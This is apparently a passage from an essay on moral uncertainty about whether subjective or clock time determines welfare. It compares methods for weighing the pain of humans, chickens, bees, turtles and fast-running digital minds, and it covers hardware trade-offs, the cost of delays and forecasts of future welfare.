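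He thinks the problem has no such solution when the doubt is moral. Multiplying all of a moral view's values by 1,000 doesn't change which actions it recommends, so nothing in the view determines how large its numbers should be when you average it with another. If you multiply the neuron view's values by 1,000, the human gets 500.5 and the elephants 251, although each view still recommends the same actions as before.

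### Is there a right unit?

People's direct knowledge of their own pain is a fairly good reason to use human units when comparing humans with chickens, but a weaker one when the two minds differ only in speed.

An upload who has lived at both speeds might remember an hour-long headache at normal speed and another at 1,000 times normal speed that took 3.6 seconds by the clock and felt exactly the same. If she sets the slow headache at 1, the fast one is worth 1 if subjective duration matters and 0.001 if clock time does. With a credence of 0.7 in subjective duration, the average is about 0.7, so the slow headache is about 1.4 times as bad. If she sets the fast one at 1, the slow one is worth 1 or 1,000, which averages about 301. She knows both headaches equally well, so her experience gives her no reason to prefer either unit.

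Using human units also gives an odd result when the other mind can reason for itself. A human with a credence of 0.7 would value the digital mind at 700 humans. If the digital mind had the same credence and measured in units of its own pain, it would value itself at only 3.3 humans. Each could say that it knows only its own pain directly, but it would still be strange for people to value digital minds about 200 times as highly as those minds value themselves.

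Another solution is to score outcomes under each moral view from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. Reducing Suffering calls this the zero-one rule. In the choice between helping one digital mind and helping 50 humans, the worst outcome is that all of them suffer, and the best is that none do. If subjective time counts, helping the digital mind prevents 1,000 of the 1,050 units of pain, for a score of 0.95. If clock time counts, it prevents 1 of 51, for a score of 0.02. With a credence of 0.7 in the subjective-time view, helping the digital mind scores about 0.67 and helping the humans 0.33. With a credence of 0.2, the scores are about 0.21 and 0.79. The rule therefore picks the option favored by whichever view you find more likely, which seems sensible in this case.

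The rule works less well in other cases. Suppose you are unsure whether only your own welfare matters or every animal's does. You could easily raise your own welfare by a noticeable share of its maximum, but not the welfare of all animals, so the rule would probably favor selfishness. Tomasik rejects it as a general method for this sort of reason.

He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability, and the views bargain over how to divide the available resources. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in subjective time might give 20% of her donations to whatever does the most good by that measure and 80% to whatever does the most good by clock time. These shares don't depend on *r*, so a small credence in subjective time can't send the whole budget to a mind that runs a million times as fast as ours.

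A parliament has more trouble with a single indivisible choice, such as the one between the digital mind and the 50 humans. Members who care about subjective time might win that vote by conceding several others, but the outcome would depend on which other votes were coming up. The parliament still seems the best of these methods for large budgets and repeated decisions, because it doesn't require a common unit that nobody can justify.

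You could multiply the ratios instead of adding them, which gives a weight of *r* to the power of *c*. The digital mind is then worth about 126 humans at a credence of 0.7 and 4 at a credence of 0.2. These answers are the same in either unit, which is convenient but isn't a reason to think they are right.

Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below use human units, as published welfare ranges do. The multipliers of 201 and 700 are therefore much higher than other methods would give for the same credences.

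### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

Shulman and Bostrom expect that, at first, the hardware a digital mind needs will rise roughly in proportion to its speed. If so, the hardware that runs one mind at 1,000 times human speed could instead run about 1,000 similar minds at human speed. The table compares the two arrangements over one clock hour.

| | Human hours, if subjective time counts | Human hours, if clock time counts |
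|---|---|---|
| One mind at 1,000 times speed | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 minds at normal speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If subjective time counts, the thousand slow minds and the one fast mind matter equally. If clock time counts, the slow minds matter 1,000 times as much. So on either view, running the thousand slow minds is at least as good if the minds are happy, and running the one fast mind is no worse if they are suffering. This conclusion doesn't require a credence or a unit, so it is much more secure than any of the weights above.

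The conclusion assumes that it doesn't matter who gets the welfare. Shulman and Bostrom point out that speeding up a mind can benefit someone who already exists. If you think morality is about helping existing individuals and not about creating new ones, you wouldn't count 999 extra minds as a benefit. You would then prefer to speed up the first mind and give it 1,000 times as much life, provided you also think that subjective time counts.

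People who measure welfare by the clock face a stranger problem. If they prefer a thousand happy minds at normal speed to one fast mind, they should prefer a million happy minds at a thousandth of normal speed even more. Each slow mind would experience only 3.6 seconds per hour, so the million together would have no more thoughts or feelings per hour than the thousand. Measured by the clock, though, they would have 1,000 times as much welfare. This is a problem in principle, even if storing a million minds might be too expensive in practice.

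Averaging across the two views doesn't help. At a credence of 0.7 in subjective time, the million slow minds have an expected value of 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,700 human hours, compared with 1,000 for the thousand at normal speed. The clock-time view determines the ranking because its numbers are larger, even though you consider it probably false. In the comparison of one fast mind with one human, the subjective-time view had the larger numbers. Anyone who uses the expected-weight formula to give priority to fast minds should therefore also be willing to fill the hardware with extremely slow ones.

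### Counting speed twice

Multiplying Rethink Priorities' published welfare ranges by subjective speed partly counts speed twice, because the ranges already include a small adjustment for it. To make that adjustment, Duffy assumed a 28% chance that an animal's flicker threshold matters for its welfare range. This figure is the product of Schukraft's 70% chance that morally relevant differences in speed exist and Rethink Priorities' 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track them. A 28% chance is equivalent to setting *c* at 0.28 in the expected-weight formula. With thresholds of 60 Hz for humans, 87 Hz for chickens and 200 Hz for bees, the multipliers are:

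- chicken: 0.28 × 1.45 + 0.72 = 1.13
- bee: 0.28 × 3.33 + 0.72 = 1.65

The published median for a bee, 0.071, already includes an adjustment of 1.65 for subjective speed. Multiplying it by 3.8, the bee's weight at a credence of 0.7, counts speed twice and gives 0.27. Dividing by 1.65 first gives 0.16. The double counting inflates the bee's result by 65% but a chicken's by only 13%.

The published median already includes the bee's 42% probability of sentience. If she also multiplies by that probability, the 0.27 falls to 0.11, which is too low. Her two mistakes partly cancel out, so the result could look reasonable.

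Multiplying 70% by 40% to get 28% may count one of the doubts twice. Flicker thresholds differ between species, so if they track subjective speed, subjective speeds must differ too. The 40% therefore already seems to include the chance that differences exist, and multiplying by 70% includes it again. This is correct only if 40% is the chance that thresholds track speed given that relevant differences exist. Otherwise the combined chance should be closer to 40%, and the bee's multiplier would be about 1.9 instead of 1.65.

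People can also count speed twice when they compare whole lives. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with half a human's welfare range and a lifespan of 10 years, against a human's 80. Its total capacity for welfare is 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80, or 6.25% of a human's. If its mind runs twice as fast as ours and subjective time counts, those 10 years contain 20 subjective years and the figure doubles to 12.5%. Someone who had already doubled the welfare range because of the animal's speed would get 25%.

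### Five minds in one ranking

To combine speed with the other factors, suppose each of five minds spends an hour in the worst state it can feel. The figures for the chicken and the bee come from dividing Rethink Priorities' published medians by the speed multipliers above and by Duffy's probabilities of sentience. The results only approximate the original ranges, because the project averaged several models after making the adjustments. The project didn't cover turtles or digital minds, so their probabilities and ranges are invented.

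| | Probability of sentience | Welfare range if sentient | Speed | Weight by clock time | Weight at c = 0.2 | Weight at c = 0.7 | Weight by subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Turtle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Digital mind | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
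| Bee | 0.42 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The digital mind ranks fourth by clock time but first once the credence in subjective time is above about 1%. The bee moves ahead of the turtle once that credence is above about 57%, so it ranks above the turtle on Schukraft's figure but below it on Mogensen's.

The order of human, chicken and bee stays the same whatever credence we give to the view that subjective time counts. Even if we were certain that it does, a chicken would need to experience time at about 3.4 times human speed to match a human, far above what its flicker threshold suggests. A bee would need to experience time at more than 10 times human speed to match the chicken, just beyond the top of Schukraft's range for honeybees.

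Both reversals in the ranking depend on the unit used. Measured in units of its own pain, the digital mind is worth a third of a human at a credence of 0.7 and an eighth at 0.2, because its 10% chance of being sentient lowers its value more than its speed raises it. The bee and the turtle are a true two-envelopes case, since each ranks higher on one of the views. At a credence of 0.7, an hour of the bee's pain is worth 1.4 turtle hours in human units, but an hour of the turtle's pain is worth 1.9 bee hours when the bee's pain is the unit.

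### Which animals to help first

Rethink Priorities expected that including subjective speed would probably change how people prioritize animals, because it orders species so differently from brain size. But the new order matters little if the gaps between species are small. If animals' speeds run from a tenth of ours to ten times ours, the fastest animal's hour weighs about 20 times as much as the slowest's at a credence of 0.7, and only 3.4 times as much at 0.2. The published range for a chicken alone is 0.002 to 0.869, a factor of more than 400. For most choices between species, better evidence about intensity would help far more than better evidence about speed.

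Speed can still decide a close case. Suppose a charity can spare either 1,000 trout or 900 salmon an hour of pain, and the two species are alike except for their flicker thresholds, which are 27 Hz for trout and 72 Hz for salmon. By clock time, the charity should help the trout. With Duffy's 28% chance that the thresholds matter, an hour counts as 0.85 for each trout and 1.06 for each salmon. The totals are then about 850 and 950, so the charity should help the salmon. If the chance is only 8% (a 20% credence multiplied by the same 40%), the totals are about 956 and 914, and the charity should help the trout.

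Rethink Priorities gives a good reason to account for subjective speed even if you doubt that welfare ranges have much practical use. The intensity of an animal's feelings varies a lot during its life, but its subjective speed probably varies much less, so a difference in speed affects almost every hour it lives.

If subjective time counts, a constantly faster subjective speed scales up a bird's good and bad hours equally, so it can't turn a life that is good overall into a bad one, or the reverse. A speed that changes with the bird's situation could. Suppose a bird has 23 pleasant hours worth 1 unit each and one terrible hour worth −20, for a total of 3. If danger doubles its subjective speed during the terrible hour, the total becomes 23 − 40 = −17. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, it would affect judgments about wild animals' lives more than a constant difference between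 species would.

### What delay costs a fast mind

Human institutions work at human speed, so even a quick response could take a long time from the point of view of a digital mind running 1,000 times as fast.

| Delay by the clock | Subjective time for the digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

If a technician leaves a fault until the next morning, a digital mind could experience more than a year of pain. Assuming the mind is conscious, at a credence of 0.2 each hour of delay is still as bad in expectation as about eight days of the same pain for a human.

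Whoever runs the mind could slow it down, but this doesn't always help. If the pain will continue until a technician fixes the fault in an hour, slowing the mind to human speed reduces the pain from 1,000 subjective hours to one. The pain still lasts an hour by the clock, so neither view counts against slowing the mind. But if the pain will end by itself after one subjective hour, it lasts 3.6 seconds at full speed and an hour at human speed. Slowing the mind then makes no difference if subjective time counts, and makes the pain 1,000 times as bad if clock time does.

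Pausing the mind avoids this problem, as long as it feels nothing while paused and someone can restart it from the same state. Operators could pause a fast mind at the first sign of severe distress and investigate afterward. Automatic monitors would have to do the pausing, because if a person took ten minutes to notice the distress, the mind would experience a week of it.

### Forecasts of future welfare

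Speed can change estimates of future welfare by a factor of 1,000 or hardly at all, depending on whether the forecast starts from the number of minds or the amount of hardware. Suppose there are one billion digital minds, all active around the clock, each with a 10% chance of being sentient and a human's welfare range. At human speed, their expected weight equals that of 100 million people. At 1,000 times human speed, it equals that of 20 billion people at a credence of 0.2, or 70 billion at 0.7. But running a billion minds at that speed would take about 1,000 times as much hardware.

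Shiller mostly counts individual minds, but he also mentions total computation as a possible measure of scale. On fixed hardware, running minds faster means running fewer of them, so hardware that supports a billion minds at human speed would support only a million at 1,000 times that speed. The total is still equivalent to 100 million people if subjective time counts, but it falls to 100,000 if clock time counts. The expected total is about 70 million with a credence of 0.7 that subjective time counts, and about 20 million with a credence of 0.2.

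A forecaster who starts from hardware and measures welfare in subjective time therefore needs to know only how much of the hardware will run future minds and how much computation a subjective hour takes. If she measures welfare in clock time, she also needs to know how fast the minds will run. She then has reason to worry if competition favors speed, because a society that replaced its happy minds with fewer, much faster ones on the same hardware would lose almost all of its welfare by that measure.
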